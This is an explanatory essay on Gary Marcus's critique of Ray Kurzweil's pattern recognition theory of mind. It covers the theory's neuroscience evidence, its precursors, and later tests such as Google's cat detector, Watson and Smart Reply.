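# Gary Marcus's critique of Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind"

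## Kurzweil's theory of how the brain thinks

Ray Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* is a popular science book about how the human brain thinks and how engineers could build a machine that thinks the same way. Kurzweil, an American inventor, argues that the brain relies on one basic method, pattern recognition, and that this method, repeated hundreds of millions of times, accounts for nearly all thought. Viking published the book on 13 November 2012. Two days later, the psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed it in *The New Yorker* and found the theory unoriginal and untested. The two men have disagreed ever since, and their later disagreements have also covered how and when machines will match human intelligence.

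Kurzweil's background is in engineering. Penguin Random House's biography on its page for *How to Create a Mind* credits him as the principal inventor of an early flat-bed scanner, software that reads print in any typeface, a reading machine for blind people and large-vocabulary commercial speech recognition. He trained his speech and character systems on examples, according to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, and at 14 he had already written a paper proposing that the brain is essentially a pattern recognizer. The theory is therefore about fifty years older than the book, and older than most of the neuroscience he now cites for it.

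Marcus, then a professor at New York University, had studied how children learn language. He had asked, for instance, why a child who used to say "went" starts saying "goed", and whether infants can learn an abstract rule after hearing a few minutes of invented syllables.

### One mechanism, repeated

Neuroscientists associate the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, with perception, language and reasoning. According to Kurzweil's pattern recognition theory of mind (PRTM), the neocortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million similar pattern recognizers. Each recognizer signals those above it when enough of the parts of its pattern are present. Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that each recognizer consists of roughly 100 neurons, for a total of about 30 billion. "It all runs the same algorithm," he said of the neocortex, but he acknowledged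 that the assumption in much of neuroscience is that different regions run different algorithms for different jobs.

In much of the introduction to *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil argues that we should expect the brain to be simple. He writes that a forest looks hopelessly complicated when described branch by branch, but its principles are easier to grasp than those of a single tree. He makes the same point with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure produced by repeating one short formula, Z = Z² + C. He even suggests that a single neuron is more complex than the overall structure of the neocortex. These comparisons show that a simple rule can produce intricate results, but determining whether the brain's intricacy arises that way requires evidence from brains.

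Some of that evidence is anatomical. In *About The Author*, an interview with himself on the book's website, Kurzweil points to the uniform look of the neocortex and to how easily one region can take over another's work. In people blind from birth, V1, a region that normally handles edges and shading, processes language instead. He also cites brain scans in which the connections of the neocortex form a regular grid. The blindness finding is good evidence that cortical tissue is flexible, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, because the regions of the cortex could share a method other than the one Kurzweil describes.

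On this view, regions differ in what their recognizers have learned. According to Fourmilab's summary of the argument in a 2014 review, the genome seems to lay down the wiring inside each module, while training adjusts the strength of the connections. Kurzweil holds that the hierarchy is not present at birth and that each person's neocortex builds it from that person's own thoughts, so that "you are what you think".

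### Reading a word

Reading illustrates the hierarchy clearly. Recognizers at the bottom respond to single strokes, such as a diagonal, a horizontal bar or a curve. They send signals to recognizers for letters, which send signals to recognizers for words. In a March 2014 TED talk, transcribed as *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, Kurzweil followed one such path from the crossbar of a capital A to the letter A and then to the word "Apple". About five levels higher, he said, a recognizer might combine a certain fabric, a voice and a perfume into the recognition that his wife has entered the room. Ten levels above that are recognizers for irony and humor. He thinks these high-level recognizers are no more sophisticated than the one for the crossbar, and that the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath them.

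Signals also run downwards. Once the recognizer for "Apple" has received A-P-P-L, it signals the recognizers for E to lower their thresholds, so that a sloppy mark they would normally reject now counts as an E. In the PRTM, recognition is thus partly prediction, and the same mechanism lets a listener follow speech in a noisy room.

An illustration, which does not come from the book, puts numbers on this. Suppose a smudge covers the fourth letter of APPLE, and the letter can only be an I or an L. The strokes that remain visible favour I over L by 3 to 1. The word level has the other four letters to go on and favours L over I by 100 to 1, since APPLE is a common word and APPIE is not a word at all. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

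odds for L = (100 / 1) × (1 / 3) = 100 / 3

The combined odds are 100 to 3 for L, a probability of 100/103, or about 97%, so the reader sees an L even though the ink looks more like an I. If the strokes had favoured I by 300 to 1, the same calculation would give L a probability of 25%, and the reader would probably notice a misprint. In his talk Kurzweil described lower thresholds, not multiplied odds, but the effect is similar. The more strongly the word level predicts a letter, the less evidence the letter level needs to recognise it.

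Kurzweil also says that the neocortex holds many copies of common patterns. In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an authorised excerpt from the book, he calls this redundancy one of the main ways to recognise the same thing in different forms, such as the letter A in different typefaces.

### Memories as sequences

This might pass as a theory of perception, but Kurzweil also wants it to explain memory and thought. For these he relies on thought experiments that readers can try themselves. He opens the book by citing Darwin and Einstein as precedents for the method.

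In one of these experiments, Kurzweil asks the reader to recite the alphabet forwards, which is effortless, and then backwards, which is surprisingly hard. He infers that memories are stored in order. If the brain stored the alphabet as something like a picture of 26 letters in a row, a person could read it off from either end, which wouldn't be possible if each letter only cued the next. Forte Labs' *A Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind*, a blogger's summary of the book, includes a similar exercise in which the reader tries to start a favourite song from a random point. Most people need to go back to the start of a verse or chorus, as they would if the memory consisted of segments, each with its own beginning.

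In another experiment, Kurzweil asks readers to picture someone they have met only once or twice. The image is usually poor. He concludes that the brain stores only sequences of patterns, not images, videos or sound recordings, and that remembering a scene means rebuilding it from those sequences. He infers that recalling something uses the same patterns that perceiving it did.

Anyone can repeat these exercises, and the effects are real, but they support less than Kurzweil concludes from them. People practise the alphabet in one direction for years, so reciting it backwards may be hard as much because of practice as because of how the brain stores it. A vague picture of a near-stranger shows that people remember little of a face they saw briefly, but the brain could still store something much more like an image of a face it knows well. Neither exercise provides evidence about the number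 of recognizers, or about whether irony and humour sit at the top of the same hierarchy that begins with strokes.

### The recipe for a machine

If the neocortex uses a single method, an engineer trying to build a mind can copy that method and leave out most of the biology. Kurzweil's candidate is the hierarchical hidden Markov model, a technique from speech recognition. He says in *About The Author* that he helped pioneer it and that its mathematics is very similar to what goes on in the neocortex.

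A hidden Markov model infers a sequence that nobody can observe directly, such as a speaker's words, from a noisy sequence that a machine can observe, such as sounds. It contains two sets of probabilities. One gives the chance that each hidden item follows the item before it. The other gives the chance that each hidden item produces a particular observation. Writing z for the hidden items and x for the observations, the model scores a candidate sequence by multiplying along it:

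P(x, z) = P(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) P(x₂ | z₂) × …

The program then looks for the hidden sequence with the highest score. For the smudged letter, the context supplies the first kind of probability and the visible strokes supply the second.

In a plain model of this kind, each step depends only on the one before, so many letters could follow a P. The hierarchical version puts small models inside larger ones. The word APPLE, for example, contains its own chain of letters, in which the second P almost certainly leads to L. Phrases can contain words in the same way, and words can contain speech sounds. The program estimates all the levels together.

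Such a system has too many settings to choose by hand, so Kurzweil proposes a genetic algorithm. The program generates many versions of the settings, tests each, keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and starts again. Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, which aims to extend the theory, notes that Kurzweil would also have the recognizers organise themselves into a hierarchy by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation of resources under a set of limits. Self-organisation matters because, as Kurzweil concedes, most existing models had fairly fixed connections and could not build their own hierarchy as a brain does.

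Kurzweil estimated that matching a brain would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second and some 20 billion bytes of memory. An ordinary desktop computer in 2012 could perform about 10¹⁰ calculations per second. He expected steady exponential growth in computing, which he called the "law of accelerating returns", to close that gap, and predicted machines at the human level by 2029. But he wrote that even a perfect copy of the neocortex would do nothing useful without an education. He proposed starting with networks that had already learned to recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, gaining roughly one conceptual level with each pass, much as people get more from a book the second time.

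He adds a few modules to this core. A critical-thinking module would scan all the stored patterns in the background for contradictions. When it found one, it would either discard the idea that most of the evidence counts against or look for a higher-level idea that reconciles the two. Another module would take open questions in one discipline and search others for patterns that might answer them.

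These additions fit poorly with a theory of one algorithm. Du Castel objects that checking for consistency and making metaphors are themselves patterns of patterns, so a unified theory should handle them without extra machinery. In the excerpt, Kurzweil offers a possible reply for the critical-thinking module. He writes that human brains have no such facility, which is why people can hold inconsistent beliefs without being troubled, so the module is an improvement on the brain rather than part of the theory of it. This reply works less well for metaphor, because people clearly make metaphors with the brains they have.

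Kurzweil also sees a role for symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, as in logic or ordinary computer code. His example is Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from data its staff have checked by hand. When asked how many primes there are below a million, it calculates the answer, 78,498, instead of looking for a page that mentions it. He thinks the ideal system would combine a PRTM-style hierarchy with codified knowledge of this sort, a combination that "essentially describes a human with a computer".

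Kurzweil addresses the objection that such machines only do statistics, which critics had raised about Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He replies in *How to Create a Mind* that Watson's techniques are mathematically very similar to those of the neocortex, so if statistical analysis does not count as true understanding, "then humans have no understanding either". This reply depends on the PRTM, because a critic who doubts that the neocortex works like Watson can accept that humans understand and still deny that Watson does.

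The goal is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kurzweil described in 2024 as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. Most attempts to reach it since 2012 have used neural networks, an approach he did not favour at the time. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and it learns the strengths of the connections between them from examples. The use of networks with many layers is called deep learning. Such networks clearly resemble a hierarchy of pattern recognizers, but Kurzweil, who likened his scheme to the brain model of the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, was unimpressed with them. He rated hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms more highly because they had worked for him in speech recognition.

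## Marcus's arguments against the theory, and Kurzweil's answer

Marcus also saw the resemblance to Hawkins, and he made it one of his complaints. His review, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, appeared on *The New Yorker*'s website on 15 November 2012. Marcus praised the book's lucid discussion of Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two founders of computer science, and liked its explanations of algorithms and its histories of Kurzweil's companies. He also summarized the theory fairly. *Brain Building?* (McCray, 2013) quotes his description of a hierarchy in which "complex entities are recognized as a statistical function of their constituent parts". He objected that Kurzweil gave readers little reason to believe the theory.

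### An old idea

Marcus wrote that only the theory's name was new. He called the theory "in the spirit of" the neocognitron, a computer model of vision that the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1980. He found it even closer to hierarchical temporal memory, a theory Hawkins had been promoting for some years.

The neocognitron reads characters through alternating layers of two kinds of simulated cell. A feature cell responds to one small pattern, such as a short horizontal bar, in one place. A cell in the next layer receives signals from several feature cells that detect the same bar in neighbouring places. It responds if any of them does, so its response doesn't depend on the bar's exact position. The next pair of layers does the same with combinations of bars. At the top, a cell responds to a whole character even if the character is slightly shifted or distorted. This closely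 resembles Kurzweil's account of reading a capital A. But Fukushima's original version had no downward signals and no way to represent time, and he offered it as a model of vision, not of thought in general.

Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, supplied most of what was missing. In his theory, hierarchical temporal memory, every region of the neocortex uses the same procedure to learn which patterns tend to follow one another, predict the next one, and pass a summary of the sequence to the region above. Predictions also travel back down. The science writer Matt Ridley, who reviewed Kurzweil's book favourably in his newspaper column, noted that Kurzweil and Hawkins both see the brain as a set of prediction machines. He added that failed predictions may go up to higher levels for conscious attention.

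| | Neocognitron | Hierarchical temporal memory | PRTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Visual patterns | The whole neocortex | The whole neocortex, up to irony and humor |
| Downward signals | None in the 1980 version | Predictions | Lowered thresholds |
| Sequences in time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Working program by 2012 | Yes | Yes | Only for parts of the theory |

Kurzweil's own contribution was fairly small. He thought hierarchical hidden Markov models detected patterns better than Hawkins's method, and he gave figures for the number and size of the modules. Even the people endorsing the book on its website do not all describe the theory as a discovery. Tomaso Poggio, an MIT neuroscientist who builds hierarchical models of vision, calls the book "a clear and compelling overview of the progress, especially in learning" in a blurb that *About The Author* reproduces.

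Marcus was largely right that the theory was unoriginal, but it could still be true. His complaint matters because Kurzweil had subtitled his book *The Secret of Human Thought Revealed*, and because the idea had been around for thirty years, so people could check how well it had worked. Marcus thought that machines based on it had done poorly.

### A theory without a model

Marcus's more serious complaint was that Kurzweil had not built a computer model of the theory and compared it with human behaviour. Psychologists had done this decades earlier for a task very close to Kurzweil's favourite example. Experiments in the late 1960s showed that people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately when it is part of a word than when it appears alone. In 1981 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a program with units for strokes, letters and four-letter words, in which active word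 units sent signals back to their letters. The program reproduced this advantage, as well as the less obvious finding that much of it survives in pronounceable strings that are not words.

Kurzweil's account of APPLE uses the same kind of downward signal, but he didn't test it against any such results. His thought experiments don't replace that test, because they predict only what everyone already knew. A model would have to predict how much more slowly people recite the alphabet backwards, where they hesitate, and how quickly they improve with practice. If it got those right, rival explanations could be compared against it.

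Kurzweil's speech recognition products, which a defender could cite in support of the theory, used hidden Markov models and worked. They show that the method can recognize speech, but people may do it in another way. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly, yet we learn little from it about how a child multiplies. The products also lacked the most distinctive part of the theory, the hierarchy that builds itself, so in 2012 there was no full model to test.

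Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist who reviewed *How to Create a Mind* for *The Washington Post* in January 2013, went further and said that the PRTM does not deserve the word "theory" because nobody can test it. That seems too strong, since neuroscientists can look for modules of about 100 neurons, and psychologists can look for signs that memories run in one direction. Marcus's complaint that Kurzweil had not tested the theory is easier to defend.

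### What a grid of fibres can show

The grid of brain connections that Kurzweil cited comes from *The geometric structure of the brain fiber pathways*, a study by Van Wedeen of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2012. The team used diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along a nerve fibre than across it, so the scan estimates which way the fibres run in each small cube of brain. In humans and four other primate species, the researchers found pathways running in three perpendicular directions, which matched the main axes of the developing brain. The pathways between regions of cortex formed parallel sheets of interwoven fibres. Ridley, who accepted the study as support for Kurzweil, compared the result to the streets and elevators of Manhattan.

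Kurzweil inferred from this regularity that the whole neocortex shares an algorithm. Marcus replied that the orderliness of a structure does not reveal its function. For example, memory chips and camera sensors are both grids of repeated elements, but they do entirely different jobs. The evidence is also less direct than it looks, because most of the fibres in the study connect regions of the brain, whereas the algorithm, if there is one, would run inside the cortex at either end of them.

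Later in 2012 Marco Catani, Istvan Bodi and Flavio Dell'Acqua argued in *Science* that the grid itself was probably an artefact of the scanning method. If a scan separates fibres poorly when they meet at shallow angles, it will mostly detect crossings close to right angles, and the brain will look more rectangular than it is. Wedeen's team stood by the finding. In a passage quoted by *Discover*, they answered that the brain's pathways are "not like London, but Manhattan", and they pointed to older anatomical drawings that showed the same abrupt corners.

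Later work offers some support for each side. Kjer, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the 3D geometrical organisation of white matter pathways*, describe the grid interpretation as debated. They scanned a whole monkey brain by diffusion MRI in cubes half a millimetre wide, then examined tiny samples with X-rays at a resolution roughly a thousand times finer. They found that fibres form sheets, but at varying angles. In the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, the sheets were up to about 45 micrometres thick and tilted by as much as 35 degrees. A single MRI cube could hold about a dozen of them, so the scans average away much of this detail. On the other side, *Rethinking tractography and neuroanatomy* describes scans of marmoset brains in which a crossing looks coarse at a resolution of 150 micrometres but shows neatly interlaced layers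 at 64 micrometres.

The layers are probably real, but it is doubtful that a right-angled grid runs throughout the brain. Marcus's argument holds whether or not the grid exists.

### The missing psychology

Marcus also objected that a book about the human mind barely discussed psychology. He said it ignored the work of Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment; the linguist Noam Chomsky; and Elizabeth Spelke, who studies what infants know. Some of their findings would have been difficult for Kurzweil's theory to explain.

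Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky described a woman, Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked people which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A pattern recognizer might well make this mistake, since the description fits the stereotype of a feminist, and that would support Kurzweil's theory. But people can see the error once somebody explains it, and Kurzweil would need to explain what the recognizers are doing then.

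Chomsky's work raises a different problem. In "Can birds that fly swim?", "can" goes with "swim", although "fly" is nearer. Speakers know this without being taught, and they follow the sentence's structure, not its word order. Kurzweil's hierarchy of phrases and words can represent such structure, but it does not explain why children settle on this rule instead of a simpler one based on distance.

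Spelke's experiments bear most directly on the theory. Infants a few months old look longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a solid shelf than at one that stopped on top of it, which suggests they already expect objects to be solid. This is a problem for a theory in which experience builds the whole hierarchy. Kurzweil might reply that a few months are enough to learn about solid objects, or that older parts of the brain supply the expectation. Either reply could be right, but the book doesn't discuss the experiments.

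Kurzweil knew that human reasoning goes wrong, and he proposed the critical-thinking module for that reason. He thought of mistakes as an engineer does, as something to remove from the next version, while psychologists treat them as some of the best evidence of how a mind works. Marcus had written a book, *Kluge*, on the idea that evolution put the mind together haphazardly. In *Gary Marcus on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), an interview a month after the review, he discussed that idea and argued that the best approach to AI lies at the intersection of neuroscience and psychology. So he had a stake in the argument, though the omissions are real whichever picture of the mind is correct.

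The philosopher Colin McGinn reached a similar verdict in *The New York Review of Books* in March 2013. He wrote that pattern recognition belongs to perception, and that Kurzweil makes no serious effort to extend it to the rest of mental life, such as imagination, moods and itches. McCray quotes his conclusion that the book is "interesting in places, fairly readable, moderately informative, but wildly overstated". McGinn is a little unfair, because Kurzweil does try to cover memory and humor, and he leaves some basic drives to the older parts of the brain. But Kurzweil promised a theory of the mind, and a theory that leaves out those drives covers only the neocortex.

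McGinn's other objection, a philosophical one, was that it is a fallacy to say that neurons recognise or read anything, because only people do. Joe Herbert, a Cambridge neuroscientist, replied in The New York Review of Books that assemblies of neurons do recognise and read things, though nobody yet knows how. McGinn answered that wings enable a bird to fly, but the bird does the flying. If he is right, much of neuroscience needs rewording, including the work of many of Kurzweil's rivals. Marcus's case does not depend on this dispute, because it is about which mechanism the brain uses, not how to describe it.

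### Why people talk and rats do not

Marcus's last main argument about the brain was that the theory is too generic. It does not explain why humans talk and rodents do not, and if both run the same algorithm, something else must account for the difference. All mammals have a neocortex, which Kurzweil emphasizes. In *About The Author* he says that the neocortex let early mammals learn complex new skills within days, and that this helped them take over from less adaptable species after the mass extinction 65 million years ago.

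Kurzweil's answer, as he told O'Keefe, is that the extra neocortex that came with *Homo sapiens* "was the enabling factor" for language, art and science. This hypothesis is plausible, since adding more of the same component can produce new abilities. But it is vague on the point Marcus pressed. If 300 million recognizers are enough for grammar, Kurzweil should say roughly how many are too few, and what a chimpanzee can do with its smaller number.

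Whales make it harder to explain human language by the size of the neocortex alone. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues counted about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, roughly twice the usual estimates for humans. Pilot whales communicate by sound, but nobody has shown that they have anything like human grammar. Kurzweil could reply that the extra tissue has to be in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where he locates the human expansion. That would save the hypothesis but weaken the theory, because the location of the tissue should matter less if all neocortex is interchangeable.

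### Software in the brain

Marcus suspected that Kurzweil had read his own companies' software into the brain. McGinn had the same thought, remarking in an extract reprinted in Berfrois' *Mind Out* that the theory "echoes Kurzweil's professional achievements as an inventor of word recognition machines". Kurzweil was open about the connection, telling NPR's *Is It Possible To Create A Mind?* (2012) that his work in AI "gives us ideas of how these techniques might work" in the brain.

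The charge is partly unfair. Kurzweil wrote his teenage paper on the brain long before he had any speech software to generalise from, so his companies' work can only have supplied the later details, such as the hidden Markov models. Engineering can also be a reasonable source of ideas about the brain. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that certain dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as a learning algorithm from computer science would require. The neurons responded to an unexpected reward, stopped responding once a signal reliably predicted it, and fell quiet if the reward then failed to arrive. Those researchers had recordings from the neurons to compare with the algorithm, but Kurzweil had no similar recordings to show that cortical modules compute the probabilities of a hidden Markov model.

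### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply to the review. When he explained the theory on NPR a month later, he did not mention Marcus. The nearest thing to an answer appeared in *Wired* in August 2017, when Tom Simonite presented Marcus's verdict alongside Kurzweil's claim that an "explosion of neuroscience evidence" supported his ideas.

Kurzweil's interviews indicate what kind of evidence he meant. In *About The Author*, he says that some of the best evidence became available in the last few months of writing. In CBC's *Building a better brain, Ray Kurzweil on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015), he said that scientists could for the first time see inside a living, thinking brain in enough detail to tell what was going on. He told NPR that a recent study had found the repeated modules his theory requires.

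He may have meant a 2011 study by Rodrigo Perin, Thomas Berger and Henry Markram, who recorded from small groups of neurons in slices of rat neocortex. They found that the neurons cluster into groups of a few dozen. The clustering is similar from one animal to the next, so it probably does not depend on experience. They speculated that these groups are Lego-like building blocks of perception. This is the best support for Kurzweil's picture, and unlike the grid, it concerns the cortex itself. But it does not show that each group recognises a pattern, let alone that it does so by Kurzweil's method. And because the animals were rats, the study does not answer Marcus's question about language.

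Christof Koch, the chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, rejected the Lego picture in *Science* in February 2013. He wrote that brains are made "out of hundreds of distinct nerve cell types", each with its own shape and signals, rather than billions of identical blocks (quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*). He respected Kurzweil's knowledge of AI but called his neuroscience inadequate, and complained that he had mistaken one brain structure for another. The variety of cells does not quite settle the matter, because a repeated circuit could contain many types of cell, as identical houses contain many kinds of part. Koch also said that data about the brain were growing exponentially while understanding lagged far behind, and that basic questions about cortical circuits from 1962 were still open. This is a stronger objection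 to the claim Kurzweil would make in 2017.

Kurzweil also told NPR about a girl who was awake during brain surgery. She laughed whenever the surgeons stimulated a particular spot. They first thought this was a reflex, but she was finding things funny, including the surgeons, who were just standing there. Kurzweil concluded that they had found one of her recognizers for humor. Unlike the grid, the case connects brain tissue with a high-level experience. But stimulating one point can activate a wider network, so the case cannot show that the spot itself recognizes jokes or sits near the top of a hierarchy.

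None of this meets Marcus's demand for a model. A program that made the same errors as people, or took longer over the same words, would have met that demand, and more brain scans cannot substitute for such a program. Kurzweil did somewhat better on anatomy. The rat study and the reuse of visual cortex in blind people are evidence about flexible, repeated tissue, but they don't show what that tissue computes.

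An earlier dispute helps explain why Kurzweil thought repetition proved so much. In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers accused him of not understanding the brain. Kurzweil replied that the genome contains too little information to specify the brain piece by piece, so the brain must consist largely of repeated modules. In the book he used the same reasoning against Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who had argued that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Ridley, who found the reply persuasive, puts the amount of information at 25 million bytes.

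The arithmetic supports part of this. Twenty-five million bytes are 200 million bits, or two thirds of a bit for each of the 300 million recognizers, too little to answer even one yes-or-no question about every recognizer. Genes therefore cannot specify the recognizers one at a time, and most of their detail must come from repetition or learning. But the genome could still encode many kinds of circuit. If each design took 250,000 bytes, about the length of a short novel, the genome could hold a hundred designs and repeat each of them millions of times. Garfinkel expected similar variety, writing that the brain probably has "many more secrets and algorithms than the one Kurzweil describes".

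## Three tests of whether pattern recognition is enough

Marcus also objected to Kurzweil's plan for a machine, arguing that engineers had already built hierarchies of pattern recognizers, with poor results. His main example was a Google network nicknamed the "cat detector", whose score of 15.8% over about 20,000 object categories he called dismal. He added that Watson, which Kurzweil had cited as a success for statistical methods, needed symbolic parts. Marcus was writing just as neural networks began to improve very quickly, so we now have far more evidence on this point than he did.

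### The cat detector

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a neural network could learn to recognize faces if nobody told it which pictures contained one. They trained a network with a billion adjustable connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

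The network has three stages with the same three-layer design, and each stage feeds the next. The first two layers of a stage work much like a pair of layers in the neocognitron, as the researchers noted. The first detects learned patterns, each in a patch 18 pixels square, and the second tolerates small shifts. The third evens out contrast by comparing each response with those around it.

During training, the network had to reconstruct each picture from a fairly small number of active units. The researchers then looked for a unit that responded more strongly to faces than to other things. The best one classified 81.7% of 37,000 test pictures correctly, whereas always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Another unit scored about 75% for cats, hence the nickname. When the researchers removed pictures containing faces from the training set, the best face unit's score fell to 72.5%,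 about the level of a simple filter, so the network had evidently learned what faces look like from those pictures.

The 15.8% comes from a separate experiment, which did use labels. The team added a classifier for each of about 22,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and trained the whole network again.

| Method | Correct answers, about 22,000 categories |
|---|---|
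| Random guessing | Under 0.005% |
| Best earlier system | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labeled pictures only | 13.6% |
| Google's network, unlabeled pictures first | 15.8% |

A system that is wrong five times out of six isn't much use, so Marcus had a point. But the score was more than 3,000 times what guessing would achieve, and 70% higher than the previous best. Many of the categories are species or breeds that most people couldn't name.

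The rate of progress was a better guide than the score. Google's network scored 19.2% on a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. In December 2012, a month after the review, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported about 33% on it with a network trained only on labeled pictures. Most of the field adopted their design within a few years.

None of this is strong evidence for or against the PRTM in particular. The cat detector had no downward signals and no memory for sequences, and its designers fixed its layers in advance. Kurzweil could have dismissed a low score for those reasons, so he can't claim the later high scores as support for the details of his theory.

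### Watson and the case for hybrid AI

On 25 November 2012, ten days after the review, Marcus published a second *New Yorker* piece, about deep learning, which he later quoted in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). He called deep learning important and useful, but said it had no way to represent causal relationships, such as those between diseases and symptoms, and "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He also expected it to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling". He wrote that the most powerful systems, such as Watson, used techniques like deep learning as "just one element in a very complicated ensemble".

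Watson was an ensemble. IBM's team, led by David Ferrucci, explained in 2010 that the program searched a large body of text for possible answers and then scored each one with many separate programs. Some compared the wording of a clue with that of a passage, while others used more explicit reasoning, for example about dates and places. A statistical model trained on old questions then combined the scores. Marcus was therefore right that Watson had symbolic parts, and Kurzweil that it chose its final answer statistically.

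Watson's answer of "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities" illustrates the weakness of relying entirely on statistics. Watson treated the category as one more piece of evidence, while a person would have treated it as a condition the answer had to meet.

Kurzweil could accept most of this, because he wanted to connect his own hierarchy to codified knowledge like that in Wolfram|Alpha. Watson is harder to reconcile with his claim that people do nearly all their thinking with recognizers alone. A hybrid design also does not guarantee success. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus himself described Watson as "once pitched as a revolution in medicine, more recently sold for parts".

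Marcus's preference for hybrid AI predates Watson. In *Not on the Best Path*, he told Hoffmann about an experiment he published in 1998, in which he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Given 1011 (eleven), such a network tends to answer 1010 (ten), because the unit for the last digit was never trained to produce a 1.

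Someone who understands the rule f(x) = x can apply it to anything. Marcus concluded that the mind works partly with variables, symbols such as x that can take any value, and that networks of this kind are good at filling gaps between their examples but bad at going beyond them. However, the rules "copy the number" and "copy everything except the last digit, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well, so the network made no logical error. It lacked the human preference for the more general rule, and a network that had learned thousands of other tasks might acquire that preference.

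Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that deep learning needs other techniques to reach AGI. He thought neural networks should handle much of perception, while symbols handle reasoning about abstract knowledge.

Some of the most prominent researchers in the field disagreed. Marcus reports in Nautilus that Hinton compared reasoning with formal symbols to the luminiferous ether, the substance physicists once thought light had to travel through. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio wrote in 2015 that the field needed to replace rule-based symbol manipulation with operations on large vectors, or lists of numbers. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich pointed out that nobody had proved any limit on what deep learning could do. Marcus agreed, but replied that poor results in reasoning and language were still evidence of a limit.

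The best argument on the other side comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He observed in 2019 that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods with more computing power had then overtaken them. If that pattern continues, a weakness in today's networks is a poor reason to add rules by hand.

### Smart Reply

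By then Kurzweil had come round to neural networks. He joined Google in December 2012, a month after the book came out. In a 2013 interview, which Knowen's *Ray Kurzweil* quotes, he spoke of "deep learning, which I would call hierarchical learning", and said that the model reflects a hierarchy in the world. That name made deep learning sound like a continuation of his theory, but the hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms he had favored in the book were no longer part of it.

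Kurzweil's Google team later used neural networks in Smart Reply, a feature that offers Gmail users three short answers to an email. Smart Reply has a more direct link to *How to Create a Mind* than any other product. In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) wrote that the way humans understand language had inspired the system's hierarchy of modules. The technical paper, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), cites the book and states that the system adopts the book's hierarchical structure.

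The system chooses from about 29,000 prepared replies. It breaks an email into single words and short phrases, gives each one a vector of 320 numbers learned during training, and adds the vectors together. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the system can distinguish them only by their short phrases, such as "dog bites" and "man bites".

The hierarchy has two layers. In the lower layer, one small network processes the body of the email and another processes the subject line, and each learns to predict the reply separately. The upper layer combines their results into a single vector for the email. Each prepared reply also has a vector, and the system scores a pair by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products:

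score(email, reply) = e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + eₙrₙ

If each vector had only two numbers, an email at (2, 1) and a reply at (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, while a reply at (1, 2) would score 4. The network learned its vectors from about 300 million pairs of emails and replies, by raising the score of the true reply above those of replies to other emails. When the team tested it on the true reply and 99 random ones, it ranked the true one first 52% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

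The new system replaced a version of Smart Reply that already assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016, *Smart Reply*). The old version read the email one word at a time and then scored possible replies one word at a time. Henderson and colleagues compared each version of the new system with the old one, setting the old network's click rate and response time at 100%.

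| New system | Clicks on suggestions | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first pass, slower second pass | 67% | 10% |
| Plus a bonus for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Plus better training samples and the two-layer structure | 104% | 10% |
| First pass only | 104% | 2% |
| Plus a faster search | 104% | 1% |

This was excellent engineering. The final system gave slightly better suggestions in a hundredth of the time. Much of the speedup, though, came from computing the reply vectors in advance, so that each new email needed only one new vector and a quick search. The two-layer structure and better training samples were introduced together, so the click rates don't show how much the hierarchy contributed. The bonus for common replies mattered more than you would expect from Kurzweil's theory. Without it, the system answered "Did you manage to print the document?" with "It's printed", when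 users were more likely to want "Yes, I did".

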